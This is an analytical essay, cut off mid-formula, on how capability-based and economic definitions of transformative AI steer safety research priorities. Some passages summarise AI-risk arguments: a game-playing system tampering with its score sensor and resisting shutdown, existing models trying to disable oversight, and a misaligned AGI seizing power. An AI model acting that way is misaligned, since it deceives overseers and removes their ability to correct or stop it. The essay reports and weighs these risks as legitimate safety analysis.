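# How competing definitions of transformative AI steer safety research priorities

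## Where the term "transformative AI" came from

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defined the term this way in 2016 to identify the kind of AI whose risks the funder wanted to work on. Researchers, companies and legislators also describe advanced AI by what a system can do, how much work it can take over, or how deeply it changes society. The same system can fit one description but not another, so anyone planning safety research has to decide which to plan for.

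When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *GDPval* (2025), a test that OpenAI built, provides some support for Brockman's claim, at least for desk work. It consists of professional tasks that take an expert seven hours on average. In updated results, graders judged the top model's work as good as an expert's, or better, in roughly 74 percent of comparisons.

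Yet US economic growth averaged about 2.2 percent over the four quarters to September 2026, close to its usual pace. Quarterly growth ranged from 0.2 percent at the end of 2025 to 4.3 percent in the latest quarter, as Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. But little of this growth seems to come from machines doing people's work. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent with the accompanying stock market boom, and calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, similarly found that AI has had small effects on productivity growth so far, and that most firms use it lightly or not at all. They did most of their analysis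 in June, before Astra came out, so their findings may already be slightly out of date. So one could say that the transformation has arrived if it is defined by AI's abilities, but has barely begun if it is defined by growth.

### Karnofsky's two definitions

The opening sentence above is, nearly word for word, the shorter of two definitions that Karnofsky (2016) gave in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Because it leaves a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed one. Under the detailed definition, AI is transformative if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

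1. AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.
2. AI systems that could perform the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
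3. Surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI-centred technology that becomes advanced enough to be, itself, the main driver of such a transition.

These descriptions already contain the kinds of definition that later diverged. The description of AI scientists is mostly a capability definition, since it depends on what a system could do, whether or not anyone lets it, though it also requires the resulting technology to change the world. Jobs and wages belong to economic-impact definitions. Under the description of surveillance and weapons, a technology qualifies by its effect on the world, whatever its abilities. The examples suggest a change in who holds power more than a change in output, which puts this description close to what later writers would call societal disruption.

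Karnofsky pointed out that neither definition strictly implies the other, though anything that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the short one. They can differ because the detailed definition uses the word "capable". A system might be able to do most jobs at a competitive price while employers are slow to buy it or the law forbids them to. It would then fit the description of jobs and wages without having brought about any transition. The glossary entry *Transformative AI* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, says that transformative AI is defined by its effects, while AGI and superintelligence are defined by their abilities. That is right for the short definition, which the Center for the Governance of AI reused in 2018, but only partly right for the detailed one.

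Beating experts at desk work also doesn't show whether a system meets the condition on jobs and wages. Many of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 were in farming, construction, transport and other physical work, which a test of documents and spreadsheets leaves out. Desk work pays better, so a system could meet the wage half of the condition well before the jobs half.

### Why a new term

Three older terms were available in 2016, and Karnofsky listed them with their usual meanings. A superintelligence, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. AGI, in the definition then on Wikipedia, is a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. High-level machine intelligence is AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. (AGI has since become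 a looser word. Most people now mean AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of tasks, and the details vary with the speaker, as OpenAI's version shows.)

All three require breadth, but Karnofsky did not think an AI system needed breadth to have an enormous effect. A system might read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, yet be poor at most other things. Or it might accelerate only one or two important sciences. A leap in surveillance could come from software that only interprets large amounts of data without human labour, although Karnofsky said that whether this counted as transformative would depend on how it played out.

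The term included such cases for two reasons. First, their benefits and dangers could differ from those of a superintelligence and still deserve attention. Second, Karnofsky's forecast of at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036, relied on there being many routes to it, not all of which involve reproducing most of what a human brain does. In the best survey Karnofsky knew of, leading researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2024 (the median answer) or 2034 (the mean). Since high-level machine intelligence is mostly harder to achieve than transformative AI, the survey gave some support to the forecast. Karnofsky thought the survey answers were largely off the cuff and gave more weight to long conversations with a few technical advisers. Widening the definition raised the probability without changing anyone's view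 of the technology, which matters for everything built on the argument.

The term's breadth made it vague. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared four existing definitions, including Karnofsky's, and judged all four somewhat ambiguous. One referred to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power without specifying what counted as radical. Economists have since adopted the term with a different emphasis. *Introduction to "The Economics of Transformative AI"* opens with the prospect of systems that match or exceed human cognition in virtually all domains, which is much closer to AGI than to the deliberately loose 2016 category.

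### How large a transition

Luke Muehlhauser, Karnofsky's colleague at the funder, wrote a short note called *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* to correct a misunderstanding of the definition. He reported that most people who encountered the comparison with the industrial revolution took it to mean a much smaller change than Karnofsky intended, probably because they had heard talk of a "4th industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to something far more modest.

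To show how large a change "transformative" is meant to describe, Muehlhauser charted six measures across recorded history: life expectancy, output per person, extreme poverty, the energy available to each person, war-making capacity (a stand-in for technology in general) and the share of people living in a democracy. The change that followed the industrial revolution is far larger than anything else on the charts, including the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars. Muehlhauser's longer essay, *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, gives the figures. Before industry, average life expectancy may have changed by about 5 years over the centuries; by 2000 it had risen by about 36. World output per person, in 1990 dollars, stayed between about $90 and $200 from ancient times until 1800, then reached $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000. By this standard, even a universal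 cure for cancer would probably fall well short of transformative.

The charts leave out happiness and social life, for which Muehlhauser found no usable long-run data. He also acknowledged that the industrial revolution might not have caused everything that followed it. Nor do the charts settle what "comparable" means. The output figures imply growth of about 2.3 percent a year per person through the twentieth century, after millennia of almost none. A second transition of the same kind could mean another large rise in living standards, which ordinary growth would eventually deliver, or another jump in the growth rate itself. People who think of AI as the next industrial revolution do not always say which they mean.

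A footnote to Muehlhauser's note is relevant to the contrast between Astra and the growth figures. The funder thought developments within a few decades might lock in the full effect of AI, but did not expect that effect to be visible by then. Similarly, the eventual effect of the industrial revolution may have been all but certain by 1810, when most of it had yet to happen. On that reading, a year of ordinary growth is weak evidence that transformative AI has not arrived. People living through the transition also could not easily confirm it, which makes the short definition hard to use for deciding what to do next.

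### Three kinds of risk

The research that a definition might favour falls under three headings. Technical alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Suppose a company rewards its customer service software for every complaint it closes, and the software learns to close complaints without solving them because that still earns the reward. Karnofsky gives a more worrying version in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a companion post from 2016. If a system that learns to play a video game by maximising its score were capable enough and not confined to the game, it could tamper with the sensor that reports the score and then try to avoid being shut down.

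Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. For example, a swindler might clone a grandchild's voice and call the grandparents to ask for money. The software does what its user intends, so better alignment with the user would not help.

Structural risk is harm that comes from incentives and interactions among many actors, and that could not have been prevented by fixing one person or one system. For example, job seekers might use AI to send out hundreds of applications each, and swamped employers might use AI to reject most of them unread. Everyone would be acting sensibly and all the software would work, but good candidates and good employers would find each other less often than before. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, separates such cases by whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted together and whether they intended it. Karnofsky's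 companion post similarly divided risks into misuse, accidents and "other risks" from widespread use. At the time, the funder was less inclined to work on the last category.

### Definitions, operationalizations and thresholds

Arguments about transformative AI often confuse definitions, operationalizations and thresholds, which drink-driving law keeps separate. The law is meant to stop people from driving when alcohol has made them unfit to drive, and that unfitness is the definition. Police cannot observe it directly, so they measure blood alcohol instead. This is an operationalization, a measurable test that stands in for the definition. The legal limit, 0.08 percent in most US states, is a threshold, the value at which something happens. The limit doesn't match unfitness exactly, since some drivers are dangerous below it and a few may be fine above it.

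Definitions in AI leave a great deal of choice about how to operationalize them. "Most economically valuable work" is part of one definition, and GDPval is one way to operationalize it. GDPval covers 44 well-paid, mostly digital occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute over 5 percent of US output. According to the research group Epoch AI, an expert sees a task and ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a human professional.

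Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, rejected that way of choosing tasks. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where very capable systems pay off most, so their test leaves out government, real estate and insurance and includes chip design, cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement. The best model scored 12 percent at the launch on November 2, 2026, and by November 26 a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken the lead, as Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. The 12 percent is not directly comparable with GDPval's 74 percent, which counts wins and ties against a human expert. Even so, the two tests give very different impressions of how close AI is to doing the work that matters. OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, which left open whether the model meets the company's own definition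 of AGI, as the news site EconoTimes (2026) notes.

Definitions could shape safety research in four ways, though researchers may instead simply pick the wording that suits work they already favour. The most obvious way is by setting the scope of the research. Karnofsky thought the idea of a globally catastrophic accident made sense only for certain kinds of AI, not for all transformative AI. Someone who starts from superintelligence will therefore think mainly about systems that escape control, while someone who starts from transformative AI also has to think about a surveillance system that does exactly what its owner wants.

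A definition also affects how soon people believe they need the research. People expect an easier condition to be met sooner, and a near date favours work on existing models over theory that may take twenty years to produce results. The definition also affects what laboratories measure. A laboratory that follows GDPval will learn a lot about the work of editors and estate agents, while one that follows GDPx will learn more about hacking, biology and AI research, where the dangers of misuse and loss of control are more direct. Finally, a definition can trigger a duty. Once a law, a contract or a company's safety plan requires a developer to test, report or stop at some threshold, somebody has to build the tests, whether or not researchers would have chosen that work.

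## Definitions based on what AI systems can do

An AI system can qualify as transformative under a capability definition even if it sits unused in a laboratory. Capability definitions differ considerably in which abilities count and how good a system must be at them.

### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades AI systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so its Portuguese translations are compared only with those of people who know Portuguese. Generality is the range of tasks on which it performs that well. A system is rated either narrow, if that range is a clearly defined task or set of tasks, or general, if it is a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills.

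| Level | Performance | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
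| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks, even if it does better on some. To reach Level 4, it would have to perform like the top one percent of skilled adults at most kinds of mental work, such as contract law, bookkeeping, songwriting and chemistry. No person could reach Level 4, because nobody is in the top one percent of most skilled occupations. Morris and colleagues think that OpenAI's definition of AGI fits Level 4 best, and that many others fit Level 2. Google DeepMind, where they worked, later built a safety plan around Level 4.

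The top GDPval result looks more modest on this scale, where it would put the model very roughly between Competent and Expert on the test's tasks.

Morris and colleagues declined to specify what share of tasks counts as "most tasks" in their scheme, though they expected it to be very high but below 100 percent. They also proposed no benchmark, so two careful people could put the same model on different levels. In September 2023, they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that the 2025 revision still has no system at Competent. But the revision kept the examples from 2023, so it is poor evidence about later models.

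The generality axis is also coarse, with only two values. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. This matters for the systems Karnofsky had in mind, because with only two values, an AI that transformed all of biology and nothing else would probably count as narrow, alongside a chess program.

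### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a more ordinary human standard, counting a system as AGI once its thinking is at least as broad and skilled as a well-educated adult's. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up over a century by studying which mental test scores rise and fall together. The theory underlies most of the intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals. The paper adapts it into ten domains worth ten points each, and a system that scores 100 is an AGI.

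| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each domain breaks down into smaller tests. Science is worth two of the ten points for general knowledge, and a model earns both by showing proficiency in any two of physics, chemistry and biology. A top mark in the Advanced Placement exam that American school pupils take is enough to show proficiency in chemistry, provided the model has not memorised the answers. Anyone can grade a model, and graders may disagree. In August 2026, the project's *A Definition of AGI* page still listed only these two models,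 with no scores for that year's models.

GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, which means it could not retain what it learned from experience. Developers work around this by feeding a model a very long text, such as a whole codebase, each time they use it. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they make a system look more general than it is.

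The total depends heavily on how the domain scores are combined. If memory storage counted for 20 points and the other nine domains shared the remaining 80, GPT-5 would fall from 57 to about 51. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part. Taking this comparison literally and scoring each system by its worst domain would give both models zero. The researchers concede that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would be badly impaired, and they recommend publishing the full profile of domain scores.

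Later papers raise the same issue. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) accepts that the underlying theory is well tested but finds that the weights, the adaptation of human tests to machines and the rule for adding up scores are still matters of choice. The definition also leaves unclear whether performing when prompted is enough. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on *Levels of AGI*, argues that existing tests miss part of human cognition and compare models with people too loosely, and it proposes another list of abilities.

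The larger problem for safety research is that the score was never meant to measure danger. None of the ten domains covers hacking or designing viruses. Hendrycks and colleagues define those abilities separately, as "Cyberwarfare AI" and "Pandemic AI", and note that such systems could arrive before or after AGI. Seven months earlier, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, went further. It argues that policy should depend on three abilities (sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research), regardless of whether a system counts as AGI. It notes that a system could fall short of AGI because it can't fold clothes and still threaten national security.

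### AI that automates AI research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has largely dropped the word AGI too. AI Futures (2025) uses a ladder of milestones, of which the main ones are:

- **Automated Coder:** an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** AI can carry out all AI research and development. Its "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, equals that of the best human researcher.
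- **Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As an operationalization, it could automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company.
- **Artificial Superintelligence:** AI is as far above the best humans as twice the distance between the best humans and the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

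The Automated Coder resembles an economic-impact definition because it depends on whom a company would employ, but a company could reach it with a model it had never sold. The group tracks coding and research because AI that does them well speeds up the development of better AI. In some of its simulations, AI advances from Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence in months, while in others the acceleration fades until more computing power is available.

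Forecasters can estimate a date for a milestone this concrete. In its August 2026 update, AI Futures estimates *u*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies. In the simplest version of the model, *u* − 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put *u* at 2 and the doubling time of *u* − 1 at five months, and guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. So *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that is 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028. Kokotajlo's median earlier in the year was mid-2028, according to AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

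The answer depends heavily on the first input, the present speed-up, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo regards 1.04 as something like a lower bound, and starting there gives an answer of more than three and a half years. Starting from 4, the average response in a survey of Anthropic's staff, gives about 13 months.

### The Riemann hypothesis and Epoch's office work

Two events in November 2026 are hard to classify under any of these definitions. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Anthropic's AI, Claude, found the proof with Alpöge.

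Three days earlier, Epoch AI had published the results of testing six recent models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that no model met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task. In an earlier round in October, the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had averaged 65 percent, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). The tasks include graphic design and planning a research project, and the models have to gather the context themselves. On the research tasks in the November round, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for a first attempt and miss the key findings.

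Under the Levels of AGI scheme, the proof is a Superhuman result in a narrow field, but it does little to raise a system's general level, which depends on performance across most tasks. Epoch's results are evidence against Level 4, and probably against Level 3, at least for work like Epoch's. Whether they are also evidence against Level 2 depends on whether Epoch's employees are better than the median person in their line of work, and on how much of "most tasks" their work represents.

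The AGI score would hardly change. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics in 2025, since that domain only tests up to calculus, so a proof that mathematicians had sought for 167 years could not add any more. At best, the proof would help with the three points GPT-5 lacked in on-the-spot reasoning. Epoch's results would also make little difference, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out specialised job skills. This is defensible because the score is about ordinary human breadth, but it means that two of the year's most informative results barely affect the score.

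Epoch's results matter more for the AI Futures milestones. Research at Epoch is remote work, so a model that falls short there isn't an expert at virtually everything. Reusing old ideas and missing key findings are also failures of research taste, the skill that separates a Superhuman AI Researcher from an Automated Coder. These failures are weaker evidence about coding ability. Strength in mathematics doesn't guarantee strength in coding either. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index while trailing Claude Fable 5.1 on its software index.

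However, the August update from AI Futures mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 equalled human experts in research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. The restriction to verifiable answers may fully explain why the evidence conflicts, because developers can train a model much more easily on work a computer can check, such as formal proofs, than on work a person has to judge, such as research plans.

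If so, models may for some time be brilliant at tasks with checkable answers and mediocre at others. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". Such a system seems more dangerous when used by a person who supplies the judgment it lacks than when it acts alone, which is a reason to prioritize misuse over loss of control for now. Planning around an average level or a total score would hide this unevenness.

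### Whether AGI should be the goal at all

On September 6, 2026, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia posted "AGI has arrived" about GPT-6 Astra. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who helped write the Hendrycks definition, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the shared term "AGI" gives researchers the illusion of a shared goal. It hides disagreements about what is worth building, which are partly political and ethical. Giving equal weight to ten mental abilities, for example, looks like a technical decision but implies a view about which abilities matter. They also argue that a vague goal makes for bad science, because almost any result can pass for progress towards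 it, and that the promise of generality lets developers put off deciding what a tool is for and who should benefit from it. They want the field to pursue many specific goals, and to let more disciplines and communities help choose them.

Morris and colleagues can reasonably answer part of this criticism. They set out nine competing definitions and the assumptions behind them because people disagreed, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit them in a footnote with avoiding the illusion of consensus. A graded definition also gives researchers and regulators a common way to compare models.

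I think the better reply separates aiming at AGI from preparing for it. Several companies are trying to build very general systems regardless of what goal academics adopt, so safety researchers need some way to describe the systems that might result. This doesn't justify AGI as a goal for the field, and a vague description of a hazard still produces vague safety work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues and *Superintelligence Strategy* take similar positions on that point, since both prefer specific targets to a general one.

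### From ability to alignment and misuse

Someone who starts from a capability definition can argue for research priorities as follows:

1. What matters is what a system can do, whether or not it is in wide use.
2. Harm that needs no wide use comes either from the system's own aims or from a malicious user.
3. Therefore research on alignment and misuse should come first.

One of Morris and colleagues' principles is to focus on "potential, not deployment". Their reason concerns measurement: laws, ethics or public resistance may keep a capable system off the market without changing what it can do. They still treat deployment as important for risk, which they argue depends substantially on the interface, the task and the user. They also grade autonomy on a separate scale because people may choose to give a very capable system little of it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents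 for Alignment and Governance* (2025), add that a general technology changes society only if it also keeps improving, spreads through the economy and prompts further inventions.

The premise therefore holds for only some harms. One user with a model that can design a pandemic virus is enough to cause a catastrophe, while mass unemployment requires millions of users.

The second premise leaves out two kinds of harm. The first is accidental. A system with no aims of its own can make a mistake even when nobody misuses it, and one serious mistake in a power station could cause harm even if the system isn't widely used. The second is structural, arising from how countries and companies react to AI. Morris and colleagues warn that the first country to build superintelligence might gain a large military advantage, which could destabilise international relations. A rival could react to that prospect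 before anyone had used the system. Companies racing to automate AI research might likewise cut back on safety testing because their competitors had.

Even if both premises are granted, the conclusion depends on a third premise, that harms which don't require wide use are worse or will come sooner than other harms. The order in which Morris and colleagues expect risks to appear only partly supports this premise. They expect risks below the Expert level to come mostly from what people do with AI. They expect job losses and economic disruption at Expert, and most of the extreme risks, including deception by a misaligned system, at Exceptional and above. Misuse therefore comes first, structural risk second and misalignment last. An alignment researcher could fairly answer that misalignment may take the longest to solve and do the most damage. There are already early signs of misalignment, such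 as the attempts by existing models to disable oversight cited in *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025).

Research on alignment and misuse deserves priority where a single copy of a system could do catastrophic harm. This argument applies fairly well to hacking, virology and automated AI research. A high level or score for general ability doesn't by itself justify that priority, and even in those three areas the argument doesn't rule out work on races between companies or countries.

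### How better alignment can make misuse easier

Putting alignment and misuse first also assumes that progress on one does not harm the other, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung dispute. They use "AGI" in a stronger sense than most people do, to mean AI that surpasses humans in virtually every cognitive capacity and pursues goals.

If such a system is misaligned, it would have a reason to seize power and resources, because they help with almost any goal, and by assumption it could do so. If it is aligned with its designers or users, whoever controls it has more power than any technology has ever given anyone, and may want something terrible. A catastrophe from misuse depends on alignment having worked, at least up to a point, because an AI that ignores orders is of little use to a would-be dictator.

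Critics of the first half of this argument object that an AI may gain little from extreme power over a moderate amount, or may find a more direct way to achieve its goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that extreme power does help achieve goals with no limit in time or space, and that a capable system could pursue its goals directly and seek power as well. Another objection is that AI may act more from habits learned in training than from single-minded planning. They answer that planning is so useful that a system worthy of the name AGI would probably be capable of it. Neither reply proves that a takeover would happen, but they claim only that the risk is credible, and they acknowledge that settling the matter would take extensive empirical evidence.

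The second half seems harder to avoid, but much depends on whom the system obeys. A model aligned with its developer could refuse a user who asks for a bioweapon. That protects against misuse by the user, but not by the developer or by a thief who copies the model and retrains it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that some approaches to alignment could, in principle, not raise the risk of misuse, but they think many current techniques plausibly do.

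One forecaster at AI Futures suspects that poor alignment and poor reasoning about evidence could delay the Automated Coder more than a lack of technical skill would. If that is right, a laboratory that solves those problems will also automate its own research sooner, which would be another awkward side effect of alignment work.

A funder who supports work on making models follow instructions should therefore ask who will give the instructions, though this is not an argument for leaving AI misaligned. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung would add research on making models robust against abuse, and on controls that still work when a model can't be trusted. They particularly emphasize good governance, which researchers have little reason to study if their definition of transformative AI covers only what the system can do.

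## Definitions based on economic output and automated work

Economic-impact definitions of transformative AI are based on either the share of human work that AI could take over or the speed at which output grows. These criteria can give very different results, though writers often treat them as equivalent. AI could become able to do most human work while the economy keeps growing at an ordinary pace.

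### Counting the work AI could take over

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) defines transformative AI as AI that significantly changes society by replacing humans in at least 50 percent of economically useful work. A collection of narrow programs would qualify if together they did half of this work. OpenAI's phrase "most economically valuable work" is a similar criterion.

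To forecast when this might happen, the researchers surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. They asked about tasks rather than jobs, since an AI system might do half of a lawyer's work without replacing any lawyer entirely. This made the questions easier to answer but moved them away from the definition, because the researchers asked when AI could feasibly do a task at least as well as a typical human, not when employers would replace workers with it. The median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5 percent of tasks in 2018 and would be able to do 60 percent by 2028. If feasibility is enough, that forecast passes the halfway mark within ten years, but it doesn't include the time employers would take to act on it.

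The survey also counted "unique" tasks. Read literally, this means driving a lorry and tuning a harpsichord each count as one task, although far more people drive lorries, so half of all tasks is not half of all work. Counting hours or wages instead would fix this. The two measures would give different answers, which is presumably why Karnofsky's detailed definition allowed either most jobs or more than half of wages.

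Any measure of how much work has been automated also needs a date for its list of jobs. Most people in 1800 worked on the land, and in rich countries machines now do nearly all of the ploughing, threshing and spinning they did. Automation passed 50 percent of the 1800 list long ago, but it might never reach 50 percent of a list updated every year, because people keep moving into work that machines can't yet do. Karnofsky used the jobs of 2016, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues used the work people were paid to do at the time of their survey.

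Some economists set the threshold at 100 percent of economically valuable tasks. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines transformative AI as AI that can perform every such task better than humans and would therefore, "if implemented", fully automate human labour. The phrase "if implemented" distinguishes what AI can do from whether it is used. Despite their economic vocabulary, most work-share definitions closely resemble capability definitions, because they use the economy's tasks to test what AI can do.

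### Growth thresholds

A growth threshold depends on actual rather than potential changes in the economy. For a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, needed a number to go with Karnofsky's comparison to the industrial revolution. World output grew by roughly 0.1 percent a year before 1700 and about 1 percent a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. Cotra therefore looked for software that would make growth ten times faster again. In an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra compared this with the current economy, which doubles about every 25 years. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* gives the resulting rate as 20 to 30 percent a year, and adds that a working estimate of when transformative AI might arrive helps the funder choose between causes.

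The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a lower bar. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast various catastrophes over four months and try to persuade one another. Eighty were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on earlier questions, and the rest were experts. Hadshar and the institute describe a follow-up survey that defined transformative AI as any scenario in which world GDP in one year is more than 15 percent above its highest level in any earlier full year.

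Doubling times make these rates easier to compare. If an economy grows by a fraction *g* each year, its size after *T* years is (1 + *g*)^*T* times what it was. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

*T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*).

At 2.5 percent, for example, *T* is 0.693 / 0.0247, or about 28 years.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 28 years | 1.9 times |
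| 3.5% | 20 years | 2.4 times |
| 15% | 5 years | 33 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 700 times |

An economy that grew 15 percent a year would be more than ten times as large after 18 years. The tournament's test is much easier to meet because it requires only one year of such growth. Taken literally, the test also counts growth from any cause, so a boom driven by cheap fusion power could qualify as "transformative AI".

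The same survey included a question about AGI, which it defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that brings about a comparably profound transformation. Superforecasters gave AGI a 13 percent chance by 2070, but gave the growth test only a 3.8 percent chance of being met. Experts gave 25 percent for AGI and 16 percent for the growth test. Many respondents evidently thought that AI might become able to replace human labour without growth reaching 15 percent in any year.

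### Rapid AI progress with ordinary growth

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) investigated that possibility in much more detail in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They surveyed people between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary for general readers, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

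Each respondent read three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Automated researchers finish in days or months what used to take years, software outperforms any freelance programmer or paralegal, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The researchers told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation or social norms might delay adoption.

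On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance and a slower but still impressive "moderate" scenario a 47 percent chance. The median economist forecast that the US economy would grow 3.5 percent a year to 2050 in the rapid scenario. Economists forecast 2.5 percent when they were not told to assume a particular scenario.

The AI in the rapid scenario would meet many of the capability definitions. A company with software better than any freelance programmer has probably reached the Automated Coder milestone, or is close to it. AI that surpasses humans at most tasks belongs at Level 4 or above on the Levels of AGI scale. The scenario even seems to satisfy Karnofsky's condition about jobs and wages. But it fails the 15 percent growth test. The economists' 80 percent range for growth in 2050 was 1 to 7 percent, and even the top of that range is less than half the threshold.

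US growth in the third quarter of 2026 was above the 3.5 percent that the economists forecast, but that rate is much easier to exceed for one quarter than to sustain for 25 years. The United States last averaged more than 3.5 percent over a decade in 1992–2001. Still, the forecast needs some explaining, because it combines robots in every factory with growth only about as fast as in the 1990s.

Many economists pointed to slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned bottlenecks, such as work that will still need people, or the years it takes to build power stations and chip factories. An ageing population, lower immigration and wars could also offset part of the gain from AI. And if many people stopped working, their former output would have to come from somewhere else.

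The bottleneck argument has a simple mathematical form. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a study from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, treat tasks as complements, meaning that more of one is worth little without more of the others. (In technical terms, they set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5.) With only two equally important kinds of work, say office work and physical work, their formula for total output reduces to

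*Y* = 1 / (0.25/*y*₁ + 0.25/*y*₂),

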